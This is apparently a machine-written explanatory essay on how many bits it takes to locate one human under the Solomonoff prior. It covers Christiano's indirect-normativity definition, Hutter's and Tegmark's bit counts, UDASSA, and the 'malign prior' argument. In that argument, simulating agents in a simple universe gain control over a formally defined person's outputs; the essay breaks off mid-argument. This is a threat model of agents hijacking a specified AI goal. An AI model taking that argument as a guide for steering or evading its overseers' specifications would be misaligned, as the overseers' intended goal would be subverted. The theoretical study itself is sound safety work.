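# The description length of locating one human under a universal prior

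## The universal prior and its use to define a human

The universal prior, also known as the Solomonoff prior, is a probability distribution over strings of data. A string's probability is the chance that a computer would print it if it ran random bits as a program. Strings that a short program can print are more likely, because random bits spell a short program more often than a long one. Ray Solomonoff introduced the distribution in the 1960s as a foundation for inductive inference, which means predicting what comes next from what has come before.

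The prior can also be used to define things. If one records enough data about a particular person, the short programs that reproduce the data should contain a description of that person. One could then refer to the person in a purely mathematical statement, without words like "human" or "brain". But the shortest programs may not be the intended ones. A program that simulates the physics of our universe produces everything else along with the person, so it must also specify where in space and time to look, which may take hundreds of bits. A program for some other universe, in which an inhabitant computes the person's data and outputs them, might need fewer. If it does, the definition refers mostly to whatever that inhabitant outputs.

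Whether this happens depends on a count of bits, and the count only makes sense once the prior has an exact form.

### Programs and their weights

A bit is a binary digit, 0 or 1. A program is a finite string of bits that a computer reads from an input tape. The reference machine is the computer on which we measure program lengths. It must be universal, meaning that it can imitate any other computer with suitable instructions.

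The valid programs must form a prefix-free set, meaning that none of them is the beginning of another. *Ultimate Intelligence Part III* (2017) gives the example of computer files that end in an end-of-file symbol. A file is over once the symbol appears, so no longer file can start with the same characters. Without this restriction, the weights could not be used as probabilities. There are 2^l strings of length l, so if each had weight 2^(−l), the strings of each length would contribute a total of 1 and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. For a prefix-free set, Kraft's inequality caps the sum at 1. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains that this cap allows the weights to be read as probabilities, or strictly as "sub-probabilities", since the total may be less than 1.

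The weight 2^(−l) has a plain meaning. If fair coin flips fill the input tape, the chance that the first l flips spell out one given program of length l is 2^(−l). *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* defines the universal prior of a string x in just this way, as the probability that the machine's output starts with x when coin flips supply the input. In symbols:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x,

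where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. The words "begins with" are there for the sake of prediction. Someone who has observed x wants to know what follows it, as *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) points out, so the programs of interest are those that print x and then carry on. The sum also needs a guard against double counting. In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) it runs only over minimal programs, which drop out of the sum any program that merely adds unused bits to one that already prints x.

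For example, suppose a machine accepts only four programs: 0, 10, 110 and 111. None of them is the beginning of another. Program 0 prints zeros forever, program 10 prints 01 repeatedly, program 110 prints 011 repeatedly, and program 111 prints ones forever. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. If the observed data are 01, only programs 10 and 110 match, so M(01) = 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. Program 10 prints 0 as its third bit and program 110 prints 1, so the probability that the third bit is 0 is M(010)/M(01) = (1/4)/(3/8) = 2/3.

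A third bit would eliminate one of the two programs. If none ever arrives, the odds stay at two to one, only because one program is one bit shorter than the other. Much of the later argument is this toy case on a larger scale.

A real reference machine accepts infinitely many programs, so the useful summary of a string is its description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. This is usually written K(x), and *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* defines it both for a string on its own and for a string given some side information. A string of a million zeros has a very small description length for its size, because "print 0 a million times" is a short instruction. A string of a million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−20) programs are more than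 20 bits shorter than n bits, so at most about one string in a million can have a program that saves more than 20 bits.

The shortest program supplies one term of the sum, so M(x) is at least 2^(−K(x)), and comparisons between hypotheses usually start from the shortest program of each kind. The other terms can matter too, because 1,024 programs that are each ten bits longer than the shortest one together weigh exactly as much as it does. The comparison ultimately depends on the combined weight of all the programs of each kind.

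### Odds between programs that fit the same data

A hypothesis, in this setting, is a program that prints the data. If one program has a bits and another has b bits, their weights stand in the ratio 2^(−a) to 2^(−b), so the odds in favour of the first are 2^(b−a). (The lengths depend on the reference machine, although the priors of any two universal machines differ by at most a constant factor, as *Realism about the external world* (2026) recalls.)

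New data change these odds only when the programs assign the data different probabilities. The general rule, given in *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), is to multiply each predictor's weight by the probability it gave to the observed bit, then rescale all the weights to sum to 1. A deterministic program gives every bit a probability of 1 or 0, so a correct bit leaves its weight unchanged before rescaling and a wrong bit reduces it to 0. The ratio between the weights of two programs therefore stays the same for as long as both print every bit correctly.

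| Difference in length | Odds in favour of the shorter program |
|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 to 1 |
| 30 bits | 1,073,741,824 to 1, about a billion |
| 300 bits | about 2 × 10^90 to 1 |

If one program is ten bits longer than another, it has about a thousandth of their combined weight, which a cautious person might still want to take into account. If it is thirty bits longer, it has about a billionth. At three hundred bits, the odds against it are about 2 × 10^90 to 1, so its weight is negligible for practical purposes.

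Yet 300 bits is less than forty characters of plain text. Suppose the longer program prints the next 300 bits correctly while the shorter hypothesis treats each of them as a coin flip. The two are then equally probable, and after another ten such bits the longer one is about a thousand times more probable. A detailed record of a human being would run to many millions of bits. An argument that rests on a 300-bit gap therefore needs both hypotheses to predict the record equally well, because any difference in how well they predict it will usually outweigh the gap.

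Two hypotheses can tie even if neither explains every detail. A brain scanner, for example, produces noise that no short program can print. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* covers this case with a theorem about hypotheses that assign probabilities to data. If ρ is such a hypothesis, M(x) is at least 2^(−K(ρ)) times ρ(x). In bits, the total length for a hypothesis is its own description length, K(ρ), plus −log₂ ρ(x), the number of bits it leaves unpredicted. If two hypotheses leave the same noise unpredicted, the second term cancels and the comparison again depends only on their description lengths.

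The same inequality is the main reason theorists trust the prior for prediction. If a 1,000-bit program prints the true sequence, the prior gives every initial stretch of that sequence a probability of at least 2^(−1000). The predictor's total loss, which is the sum of −log₂ of the probability it gave each actual bit, is therefore at most 1,000 bits. Sterkenburg proves more generally that, on every sequence, a mixture of predictors does worse than any one of its members by at most −log of that member's initial weight. The predictor loses at least one bit each time it gives the true next bit a probability of one half or less, so it can make at most 1,000 such errors over the whole infinite sequence. This guarantee covers only the bits that arrive, so it does not apply to the third bit of the toy example when the data stop at the second.

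Sterkenburg also questions the word "universal". He draws on the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that no computable method can eventually detect every computable pattern. Given any computable method, one can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a bit that the method considers no more likely than the alternative. The sequence is computable because the method is, but the method never learns it. The universal prior escapes this argument only because no algorithm computes it exactly. Algorithms can approximate it ever more closely, but they cannot determine how close the approximation is. Sterkenburg concludes that the approach does not provide a universal prediction method in the sense its advocates wanted, and he questions whether it provides a real foundation for Occam's razor, the preference for simple theories.

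These objections are serious for the prior as a theory of what a reasonable person should believe, but less serious for its use in definitions. A definition has to be exact, and it can be exact even if it can't be computed and nobody believes what the prior favours. For the same reason, a definition that uses the prior picks out whatever the weights determine, even for someone who thinks the prior is a poor guide to belief.

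### Christiano's definition of a person

The problem arose from an attempt to write down a goal for a powerful AI system. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Paul Christiano (2012) formalized an idea that he credited to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Indirect normativity means specifying a process that would work out human values and then adopting its result, instead of listing the values directly. Christiano considered his version the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a system pursued it without restriction, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

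The construction has three parts. H is a mathematical description of one particular human. One collects data about the person, especially neuroimaging data, and defines H through a brute-force search for the simplest models that explain the data. T is an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory, which H may use freely. T could be a Turing machine with an input tape or a formal specification of Python with unlimited memory. U is the number that H outputs after as much thought and computation as H chooses to use. The AI system's goal is to maximise U.

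An AI system could affect a number that a mathematical definition already fixes, because the number depends on what H does with the computer. With unlimited computation, H could first build a pleasant place to work and a community of other simulated people to work with. Together they could settle what they care about, reconstruct worlds like ours inside T, look at how the AI system behaves in them, and choose a high or low number accordingly. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog essay that criticises the proposal, describes the output as a utility function that the simulated person thinks up. In Christiano's version, the output is a single number, and any values used to choose it stay inside the simulated deliberation.

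Nobody runs the search or the deliberation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the definition of U with the sentence "let n be the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which fixes n exactly although nobody can work it out. An AI system would likewise have to reason about U without computing it. It might conclude, for instance, that H would give a low number to a world full of torture, because people mostly abhor torture and H is a person. This reasoning depends on the data in the definition, and Wei Dai, an early critic, asked what would remain of it if a cryptographic hash replaced the data.

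The essay's main objection is that the builders of a brain model must decide what to leave out, and that each such decision is also a moral one. Its example is hunger. Hungry people reason badly and are less charitable, which is a reason to leave hunger out, but the capacity to go hungry is also part of what makes people care about the suffering of others. The objection has force against a model that engineers assemble by hand. Christiano's definition partly escapes it, since nobody directly chooses what the model contains. The search returns the simplest model that reproduces the data, so if hunger affected the recorded behaviour, a good model has to include it. People still influence what the model contains when they select the data and the measure of simplicity, and the measure of simplicity matters far more than it seems to at first.

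### Beyond the record

The data come from an ordinary life, or from a laboratory where the person looks at pictures and answers questions. The definition then puts H in a situation no human has ever been in. H sits at a terminal with unlimited computing power and may deliberate for what feels like centuries. H will probably realize quite early that the situation is hypothetical, since real computers have limits. The data do not and could not cover this situation. H must therefore be something that gives a response to any input, and the value of U depends entirely on responses to inputs the person never received.

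Formally, the record consists of a series of stimuli s and a series of responses r. The relevant description length is K(r|s), the length of the shortest program that turns s into r. One finds programs that do this, gives them a new stimulus, and reads their outputs. A great many programs reproduce the record exactly but give different outputs for new stimuli.

The prior gives little weight to some of the bad programs because they are very long. The crudest is a lookup table, which contains the record and copies it out. It fits the record perfectly but has nothing sensible to print after the record ends. If the record has a billion bits and a model of the person can reproduce it with a program half as long, the prior favors the model over the table by a factor of 2 to the power of 500 million.

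The data also count against slightly faulty models of the brain. A mind that small errors disrupt is in one respect easier to identify, because the errors cause wrong predictions within the record, and each wrong prediction lowers the faulty model's weight. With enough data, the models that survive should be close to the real person in most of the ways that matter. This makes it less likely that a small error, harmless over a few days of recorded behaviour, would grow over simulated centuries until H was no longer recognisably the same person.

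This protection works only against programs whose errors show up in the record. A program might print the record perfectly for some reason other than being a model of the person, and then print something quite different afterwards. Nothing in the record counts against such a program, so its influence on H depends on its length, just as the prediction of the third bit in the toy example depended on one program having two bits and the other three. In ordinary use, a predictor misled by such a program makes one bad prediction and then discards the program when the true answer arrives. The definition of H allows no such correction, because the person never sits down at the terminal and so no true answer ever arrives.

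Four months before he published the proposal, Christiano (2011) raised the worry in *Hazards for formal specifications* that the simplest program that reproduces a person's data may describe a universe in which someone with vast computing power generates those data on purpose. A formal definition of the person would then give control to that someone, who can supply data that match the record until it ends and then supply any data they choose.

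### The argument

A physics hypothesis is a program that runs the laws of our universe and reads the person's data off the place where the person is. Its length is the number of bits needed to specify the laws, the location (where and when to read), and the reading rule (how to turn the physical states there into a string of data). A simulation hypothesis is a program that runs some universe, ours or another, in which a simulator produces the person's data and delivers them as output. This program also needs laws and a way to find the output, but it need not specify where on Earth the person lives, because the simulator handles that.

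Suppose, purely for illustration, that a physics hypothesis needs 300 bits for the location and a simulation hypothesis needs 270 bits in their place, all else being equal. The 30-bit difference favors the simulation hypothesis by about a billion to one. H's first response at the terminal would then be whatever the simulator chooses, except for about a billionth of the weight. So even a small saving can make the definition pick out something other than the actual person, whether or not that person lives in a simulation.

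The conclusion follows from the premises by arithmetic on the odds, so anyone who rejects it has to find fault with one of the first three steps.

1. A physics hypothesis carries a location cost, because the universe it simulates contains an enormous number of places from which a program could read data and only a few of them yield the data of this person.
2. Some simulation hypothesis is shorter in total, even after one counts every bit it needs to arrive at a simulator who outputs the data of this person.
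3. Both hypotheses reproduce all the data in the record, so no part of the record favours one over the other.
4. Therefore the simulation hypothesis outweighs the physics hypothesis by 2 to the power of the difference in length, and it dominates the definition: what H does in any situation outside the record is, for nearly all of the weight, what the simulator outputs.

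## How many bits a location costs

The main reason to expect a simulation hypothesis to be shorter is that a physics hypothesis must specify where and when to read. We can partly calculate how many bits this takes. But the location is only one part of the program, and some other parts are larger and much harder to estimate.

In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, Hutter (2009) wanted a rule for choosing between theories of the whole universe. He noticed that a theory can contain everything we observe and still predict nothing, because it doesn't specify where we are in that universe. In his account, a complete theory specifies the initial conditions, the laws by which the universe changes, the observer's location, the random noise, and what the observer can perceive. A physics hypothesis for one person's data needs the same five parts, except that the reading rule replaces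 the observer's perception.

He then divides the program in two. A part q generates the universe as one enormous string of bits, and a part s takes that string as input and extracts the observer's data. Among all the pairs that reproduce the data so far, he selects the pair with the smallest value of

Length(q) + Length(s).

q contains the laws and initial conditions, and s contains the location and the reading rule. If the theory only gives probabilities, the description length also includes the number of bits the theory leaves unpredicted, |log₂ P(o)|, where o is the observed data.

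Only the sum matters, because a change that shortens one part can lengthen another. Hutter's example is the dispute over whether the planets orbit the Earth or the Sun. An Earth-centred model describes the sky as astronomers see it, so s can be short. A Sun-centred model needs a longer s to convert its positions into what someone on Earth would see. If both fit the astronomical tables equally well, the Sun-centred model is better only if it shortens q by more than the conversion adds to s.

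### Laws, initial conditions and the reading rule

Hutter gives an admitted guess for the length of the laws of physics. He supposes that the standard model of particle physics and gravity, including the mathematics they rely on, would fill about three pages of formal logic. A C program that simulates the universe might take ten pages, or about 20,000 characters, which is 160,000 bits at eight bits per character. He conjectures that the shortest program could be a tenth as long, or 16,000 bits.

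These two figures differ by 144,000 bits, several hundred times any sensible estimate of the number of bits needed to locate a human-sized target. The standard model's measured constants alone, of which there are about 20, take about 660 bits if the program needs each one to ten decimal digits. So nobody can currently estimate the total length of a physics hypothesis to within a few hundred bits. This uncertainty cancels out of the comparison if the simulator lives in our own universe, because both programs then run the same physics, but it remains if the simulator lives in a universe with other laws.

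The initial conditions of the universe might take very few bits to specify. Cosmologists usually describe the slight unevenness of the early universe as a random field. If the field has a simple statistical form and looks the same on average in all places and directions, a single function of distance fixes its statistics. Tegmark (1996), in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?*, assumed but did not claim to show that the universe began in a state about as easy to describe as the vacuum of a physical theory. But a statistical description leaves out which regions were denser than others, and without that information a program cannot produce the Milky Way, let alone a given person. In Tegmark's account, the missing information is in the choice of a quantum branch, so specifying the branch takes many bits even if the initial conditions take few.

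Hutter does not estimate how many bits the reading rule takes. He uses a video camera as the observer to avoid the difficulties of human perception, and suggests that in humans the signals in the optic nerve and other sensory nerves could serve as the camera's output. A camera has an orientation as well as a position, and specifying the orientation to within about one degree takes 24 bits. The rest of the rule has to convert physical states into a string in the same format as the record. Even a rule of 100 characters would take 800 bits, so the choice of which rules to allow, which is disputed, could matter more than the location.

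### An address in space and time

An arbitrary whole number n takes about log₂ n bits to write down, as *The Beginning and the End* (2013) notes in criticizing the claim that a multiverse is simpler than a single universe. If a program divides its simulated universe into N numbered cells, an address therefore takes about log₂ N bits. The estimates below are illustrations calculated from standard values for the size and age of the universe, not figures from Hutter or Tegmark.

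The observable universe, the part whose light has had time to reach us, is a sphere about 8.8 × 10^26 metres across. Physicists have little reason to consider a grid with cells narrower than one Planck length, about 1.6 × 10^(−35) metres, the scale at which they expect ordinary ideas of distance to fail. The sphere contains about 8 × 10^184 cells of that width, so specifying one takes log₂(8 × 10^184) ≈ 614 bits. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, which is about 8 × 10^60 steps of one Planck time, the time light takes to cross a Planck length. Specifying one step takes log₂(8 × 10^60) ≈ 202 bits.

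A human being is a much larger target, so the cells can be 10 centimetres wide and the time steps one second long. That gives about 3.6 × 10^83 cells and 4.4 × 10^17 steps. The address takes 277.6 bits for space and 58.6 bits for time, or about 336 bits in total.

These two results agree for most purposes, because a finer grid makes each address longer but also gives the person more correct addresses. A 10-centimetre cell contains about 2^337 Planck-sized cells. Each of these has an address about 337 bits longer than the address of the large cell, so a program that uses it has 2^(−337) times the weight. If the reading rule works from any of them, there are 2^337 such programs, and their total weight equals that of the one program with the coarse address. The number of bits needed to specify the location is therefore −log₂ of the share of all places and times from which the rule would extract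 the right data. The Planck-scale figure applies only to a rule that works from a single starting point.

The 336-bit address does not account for motion. The Earth travels around the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, so a person crosses a fixed 10-centimetre cell in about three microseconds. A program with fixed coordinates has to time its first reading to within that interval, which takes about 18 more bits, and then needs an instruction to follow the matter it has found for as long as the record lasts. The computer must also be able to tell where the address ends, because valid programs form a prefix-free set. One common code puts the length of a number before the number itself, which adds about 16 bits for a 336-bit number. A program that already contains the size of the grid does not need these extra 16 bits.

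### Lists of stars and people

Hutter prefers to specify a place by its position in a list rather than by coordinates. His program sorts all the stars that have ever existed by the date they formed, then picks out the Sun by its position in the list. He puts the number of stars at very roughly 3 × 10^22, so this position takes about 75 bits. Picking the Earth from the eight planets takes 3 bits, and picking one human being from 7 billion takes 33. The total is 111 bits, though Hutter does not add the figures up himself. He says only that an address in coordinates "requires more but still only very few bits".

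A few hundred bits are negligible for Hutter's purpose, because he compares theories that differ enormously in how much of the data they predict. This is a good reason to accept theories in which humans occupy an unremarkable spot in a huge universe. But when two programs predict the data equally well, the same few hundred bits determine which one the prior favors. Hutter's method of counting location bits therefore applies to the definition of a person, but his conclusion that they are negligible does not.

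Selecting one of the 8.2 billion people alive takes 32.9 bits, and this figure hardly depends on the date of the estimate. It assumes that the program already contains the present time. A program without that information could instead use about 37 bits to select one of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived, and another 31 to select one second of an eighty-year life.

Hutter's list positions take so few bits only because his figures leave out the tests needed to make the lists. A simulation of particles and fields does not come with a list of stars or people, so the program has to contain a test that recognises stars, another for planets and another for human beings. Coordinates need no such tests. Since the list positions take 111 bits and the coarse address takes 336, the list is shorter overall only if all the tests together fit into 225 bits, which is about 28 characters of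 text. A test for stars might be short, since a star is a large ball of matter above a certain temperature, but a test for human beings, stated in terms of particles, seems unlikely to fit into 28 characters.

Combining the two methods avoids the hardest test. The program could find the Sun and the Earth from Hutter's list, which takes 78 bits, and then use coordinates on the Earth's surface. That surface has about 5 × 10^16 squares of 10 by 10 centimetres, so choosing one takes 56 bits. Choosing one of a hundred layers in the first ten metres above the ground takes 7 bits, and choosing one second in the Earth's 4.5 billion years takes 57. The total is just under 200 bits, nearly 140 fewer than plain coordinates take. However, the program also needs tests that recognise stars and planets and a convention for where longitude starts, so the combination is shorter only if these additions take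 fewer bits than it saves.

| Method | Bits for the choice | What else the program must contain | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates at the Planck scale | 614 for space, 202 for time | Nothing that recognises objects | Arithmetic |
| Coordinates to 10 cm and one second | 336 | An instruction to follow a moving person | Arithmetic |
| Star and planet from a list, then coordinates on Earth | Just under 200 | Tests for stars and planets | Hutter for the star and planet, arithmetic for the rest |
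| Star, planet and person from lists | 111 | Tests for stars, planets and humans, and a present moment | Hutter's three figures, added up |
| One of 8.2 billion living people | 33 | Some way to find people at all, and a present moment | Arithmetic |

### The first place where a pattern occurs

A program could also search for a distinctive pattern. It might contain the pattern X and an instruction to start reading where X first occurs. This replaces coordinate bits with pattern bits, and usually doesn't make the program shorter.

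Suppose a program locates a person by searching 2^336 places for X, a random-looking string of 100 bits. Chance alone would produce X at about 2^236 of them, so the program needs 236 bits to specify the right match. With the 100 bits for X itself, the total is 336, the same as specifying the place directly. A pattern of 200 bits would leave about 2^136 matches, and the total would still be 336. Specifying the first match takes few bits, but it helps only if the person is there.

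A pattern saves bits when it is rarer than the length of its description suggests. If 60 bits were enough to describe a kind of object, and the universe contained only a thousand of them, picking one would take about 10 more bits. A person beside that object could then be located with about 70 bits, plus the bits needed to specify a short distance. Manufactured objects are the most likely candidates. For example, a memory chip that holds the first thousand prime numbers is easy to describe and presumably exists only where there is technology. It is unknown whether a short description of this sort leads to any particular human, so every estimate based on coordinates or lists is an upper limit.

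For a typical person, the location cost also cannot be much below 33 bits, whatever method the program uses. If the laws, the quantum branch and the reading rule stay the same, each of the 8.2 billion people alive needs a different string to single them out. Only about 8.4 million strings (fewer than 2^23) are shorter than 23 bits, so at most about one person in a thousand can have a location cost below 23 bits.

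This lower limit assumes that the program starts with no information about the person. Under Christiano's definition, however, the program receives the recorded stimuli as input. It could search the simulated universe for a place where somebody receives exactly these stimuli in the same order, and read the responses there. A long random series of test pictures would probably occur in only one laboratory, so the search would replace almost all of the address. But the program would then need instructions for recognising the pictures as physical events. These instructions are part of the reading rule and could easily take more bits than the address they replace.

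### Larger universes

The estimates so far cover only the observable universe. Inflation, the theory that space expanded extremely fast at the beginning, implies that the whole universe is vastly larger than the part we can see. Every tenfold increase in volume adds 3.3 bits to an address. If the universe is a thousand times wider than its observable part, its volume is a billion times larger and the address needs about 30 more bits. In an infinite universe, the addresses cannot all have the same length, but a program can still number every cell by giving longer addresses to cells farther from its starting point.

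The number of bits needed to locate a person depends on the share of places that yield the right data. This number rises with the volume of the universe at first, but a large enough universe contains other places that yield exactly the same data. Once doubling the volume also doubles the number of such places, their share stays constant and the number of bits stops rising. By then, the location takes an enormous number of bits, because any given region is extremely unlikely to produce this person.

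Hutter's extreme case is a universe that consists of the whole numbers written one after another in binary (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on). A very short program prints this string, and every finite string occurs somewhere in it, including a complete description of our universe. But a program that reads our universe from the string must specify where the description begins. This takes about as many bits as writing out our universe directly, so the theory with the shortest laws becomes the longest once the location is included.

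*A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (Schmidhuber, 1997) describes a program that runs every possible program, and so computes every computable universe. It gives every second step to the first program on the list, every second remaining step to the next, and so on, so that each makes progress. This master program is very short. Most individual universes have no short description, so it takes fewer bits to specify a program that computes all of them than one that computes a typical universe.

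The saving disappears when the description has to pick out one person inside one universe. To point to our universe among Schmidhuber's, a description has to identify the program that computes it. Hutter shows that this takes as many bits as giving the laws and initial conditions directly, plus a fixed number for the master program. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) therefore recommends Hutter's sum as a remedy for multiverse theories that contain too much to predict anything.

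### Random outcomes and quantum branches

Quantum mechanics raises the same issue within our own universe. According to Tegmark, the early universe could not have been perfectly smooth, because of the uncertainty principle. It must have been in a superposition, a combination of many states with slightly different densities. Gravity made dense regions denser, so tiny differences between these states grew into large ones. If no process removes any of the states, the wavefunction of the universe today still contains all of them as separate branches. In one branch the Earth formed where it did, and in another it formed a metre further north. Decoherence, which results from constant contact with light and other particles, keeps the inhabitants of each branch from noticing the others.

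The wavefunction as a whole stays easy to describe, since the laws and the initial state are enough to compute it, but a single branch is hard to describe. In Tegmark's example, an experimenter measures the spins of n atoms, each equally likely to turn out up or down. Afterwards the wavefunction contains 2^n versions of her, each with a different list of results. The wavefunction's description is no longer than before, but describing one version's list takes n bits. Tegmark compares this to the numbers between 0 and 1, which are easy to describe as a set even though a typical one has infinitely many digits with no pattern.

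Tegmark points out that his argument fails if measurements make all the other branches vanish, since each spin measurement would then add a bit of information to the universe. This makes little difference to the length of a physics hypothesis. After n measurements, the program needs n bits either way, to specify which branch to read if they all exist or the measurement outcomes if only one survives.

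*Is the Universe Really So Simple?*, a reply to Tegmark, objects that physics deals only with the information that someone inside a branch perceives. Whether or not this is right about physics, it fits the definition of a person, because the program has to reproduce a record that comes from inside one branch.

Schmidhuber explains that a program can encode likely events in few bits and unlikely ones in many. An event with a probability of one half takes one bit, and an event with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. The program needs to specify only the outcomes that affect the data. If an atom in a distant star could have decayed a second later without changing the data, the weights of all the branches that differ only in that decay add up.

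Even so, many bits matter. A parent passes on one chromosome from each of 23 pairs, so the selection takes 23 bits per parent, or 46 for both, if each choice is random and we ignore the exchange of segments between chromosomes. Tracing a person back to their eight great-grandparents involves 14 such selections, one for each parent of each descendant. Together they take 322 bits, nearly as many as the address to 10 centimetres and one second. This figure is illustrative, since a record of behaviour may not depend on every chromosome, but it covers only three generations of the history of life. Noise in the person's brain and in the scanner could take millions more bits. Hutter accepts that chance adds "huge additive constants" to otherwise elegant theories.

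Most of these bits would be unnecessary if the randomness were only apparent. Schmidhuber considers it possible that a short algorithm produces everything physicists now regard as noise. Hutter illustrates the difference with the binary digits of π. Someone who takes them for coin flips needs one bit to specify each new digit, but a program a few lines long can compute them all. Nobody has found such a program for quantum outcomes. Unless one exists, specifying the branch probably takes far more bits than specifying the location. It then matters a great deal whether a simulator has to specify the same outcomes, because if it does, those bits cancel.

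### UDASSA

Several people have based a theory of what an observer should expect on the number of bits needed to locate that observer. The theory is called UDASSA, for "universal distribution" plus "absolute self-selection assumption". According to *UDASSA*, an entry in Issa Rice's wiki, Wei Dai first proposed it on an email list devoted to the idea that everything possible exists, and Christiano seems to have reinvented it in 2011. Hal Finney, another member of the list, stated it briefly in a July 2005 message, *UD + ASSA*.

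UDASSA combines the universal prior, also called the universal distribution, with the self-selection assumption. Under this assumption, one regards one's present moment as a random draw from all observer-moments, which are stretches of experience too short for anyone to notice a change. The prior determines how likely each observer-moment is. According to *Summary of UDASSA*, most of the weight of observers like us probably comes from programs with two parts, one that creates a universe and one that selects the observer within it. Both parts can be short compared with a program that contains all the information about the observer. The summary offers this as a strong suspicion and gives no bit counts.

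UDASSA implies that observers who take fewer bits to locate are more probable. Suppose two people in the same universe have exactly the same experiences, but one takes ten fewer bits to locate because they live beside an object with a very short description. Anyone who has these experiences should then bet at odds of about a thousand to one on being the person beside the object. Many people will find that absurd, since both are equally real and neither can tell any difference.

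However, the unequal weights help with a problem in assigning probabilities. An infinite universe may contain infinitely many people with the same experiences, and giving each of them the same positive probability would make the total exceed 1. Weights that shrink as addresses get longer can add up to a finite total. LessWrong's *UDASSA* mentions another advantage, which is that the disagreement between UDASSA and any other rule for sampling observers has a limit that depends only on the other rule's complexity.

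Dai later gave the theory up in favour of updateless decision theory, which is about choosing a policy in advance instead of working out who one is. Christiano, replying to Dai in the comments on his own post *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, hoped that the approach might explain the Born rule, which gives the probability of each outcome of a quantum measurement. He suggested that the more likely outcomes might be those with more ways to specify an observer who sees them. If this worked, the same count would determine the number of bits needed to specify a branch and a place, and physics hypotheses would not need a separate instruction for choosing between branches.

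The objection about the two identical people is to UDASSA as a guide to belief, so it doesn't apply to Christiano's definition. Both have another weakness, because nothing guarantees that the shortest program has separate parts for the universe and the location. It might use the same bits for both, for example by reading the code for the laws as a number and going to the cell with that number. Few people would live in that cell, but a less obvious overlap could shorten the program for many more. The total length of the five parts is therefore only an upper bound on the length of the shortest physics hypothesis.

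## How a simulation hypothesis could be shorter

A physics hypothesis needs a few hundred bits for the location and more for the reading rule. A simulation hypothesis also runs a universe and reads a string out of it, but with an added step in which a simulator in that universe singles out the person whose data the string contains. It can be shorter only if the simulator does this with far fewer bits than an address takes.

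Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, uses an invented programming language to show how an extra step can shorten a program. The language is Python, except that every letter outside quotation marks must be written ten times in a row. An instruction to print "Hello, world!" then takes 67 characters. The exec command runs quoted text as a program, and letters inside the quotation marks are written normally, so the same instruction takes 66 characters with exec. Using exec adds 44 characters but saves nine on each letter of code it runs, so it shortens almost any longer program. A program that describes a person might likewise use a fixed number of bits to reach a simulator and save more than that on the description.

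### Four programs that predict one human

Xu compares four programs that predict what a particular human will type next. The first simulates the human and their immediate surroundings, the second simulates the whole Earth, and the third simulates our universe from its beginning. The fourth simulates a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours, and outputs what the human types in their simulation.

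The universal prior considers only a program's length and ignores its running time, so a program that computes 13.8 billion years of history to produce one keystroke has no disadvantage. In the local simulation, the human is easy to pick out because the simulation contains little else, but the program has to contain a complete starting state for the human and the room. One bit for each of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons would take 86 billion bits, compared with 336 for the coarse address in the universe. The program for an Earth simulation needs an even longer starting state and also has to pick out the human. The universe as a whole may have begun in a state that takes few bits to describe, so Xu thinks simulating all of it is probably the shortest of these three options, although picking out the typing is likely to be very complicated.

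The figures of 86 billion and 336 exaggerate the difference. If quantum outcomes are random, the universe program also needs bits for every outcome that shaped this brain and affects the data. The local program doesn't need bits for outcomes from before its starting point, because the starting state already includes their effects. The universe program's real advantage is that the features all human brains share follow from the laws and from evolution, while the local program has to describe them.

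Whether the program with the other universe is shorter depends on that universe. Xu says that if its laws are simpler than ours, it could work like the exec command. The program would run the simpler universe and pick out the human in the simulation there.

### Christiano's argument

Xu's article expands on Christiano's *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016). In Christiano's example, someone builds a camera for an AI system, which uses the universal prior to predict the camera's data and makes economically significant decisions based on the predictions. His argument also applies to the definition of a person, with the record in place of the camera's data.

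The argument starts with a huge universe that has simple laws and runs for a very long time. Christiano thinks it quite likely that life appears somewhere in this universe and gradually spreads until agents control most of it. An agent is anything that has preferences and acts on them, which Christiano calls a "consequentialist". The program doesn't have to describe the agents, because they develop from the laws.

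He expects such a universe to take very few bits to specify, because he guesses that Turing machines with only two to four internal states can run universes rich enough for life. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of instructions. With two symbols and one tape, the table of a four-state machine has eight entries. Each entry uses 4 bits to specify a symbol to write, a direction to move and the next state, so the whole table takes 32 bits. This calculation shows how short the description would be if he is right, but it isn't evidence that so small a machine could contain life.

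Xu estimates a description length using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live or dead cells that change at each step according to the states of their neighbours. Programmers have written the game in 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes in different languages, and Xu estimates that the shortest version contains about 4 bytes of information. He allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern of 8 by 8 cells and 2 bytes for a rule that reads the output. He puts the total at perhaps 16 bytes, or 128 bits, with a reasonable range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The starting pattern is the weakest part of the estimate. A pattern of ten live cells can grow forever, and in a variant of the game a pattern of twelve can copy itself, but neither result shows that 64 cells are enough for intelligent life to develop.

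Next, the program needs a rule that reads a string out of the universe. In a grid of cells, the rule might output the state of one particular cell at regular intervals. Xu also mentions rules that check whether a region contains a certain pattern, or whether the total number of live cells is odd or even. Christiano thinks such a rule takes only a few bits.

The agents then have to control the places from which such rules extract bits. Christiano supposes that they eventually understand their physics and the initial conditions of their universe completely, which he considers a likely outcome for human physics over the next billion years. They can then work out the simplest ways to extract bits from their universe. If their universe is a grid that began with a single live cell, that cell's position is an obvious candidate. They write their message at the most promising places, several at once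 if they can, and leave the rest of their universe alone. Whether agents could know enough about the program to do this is disputed.

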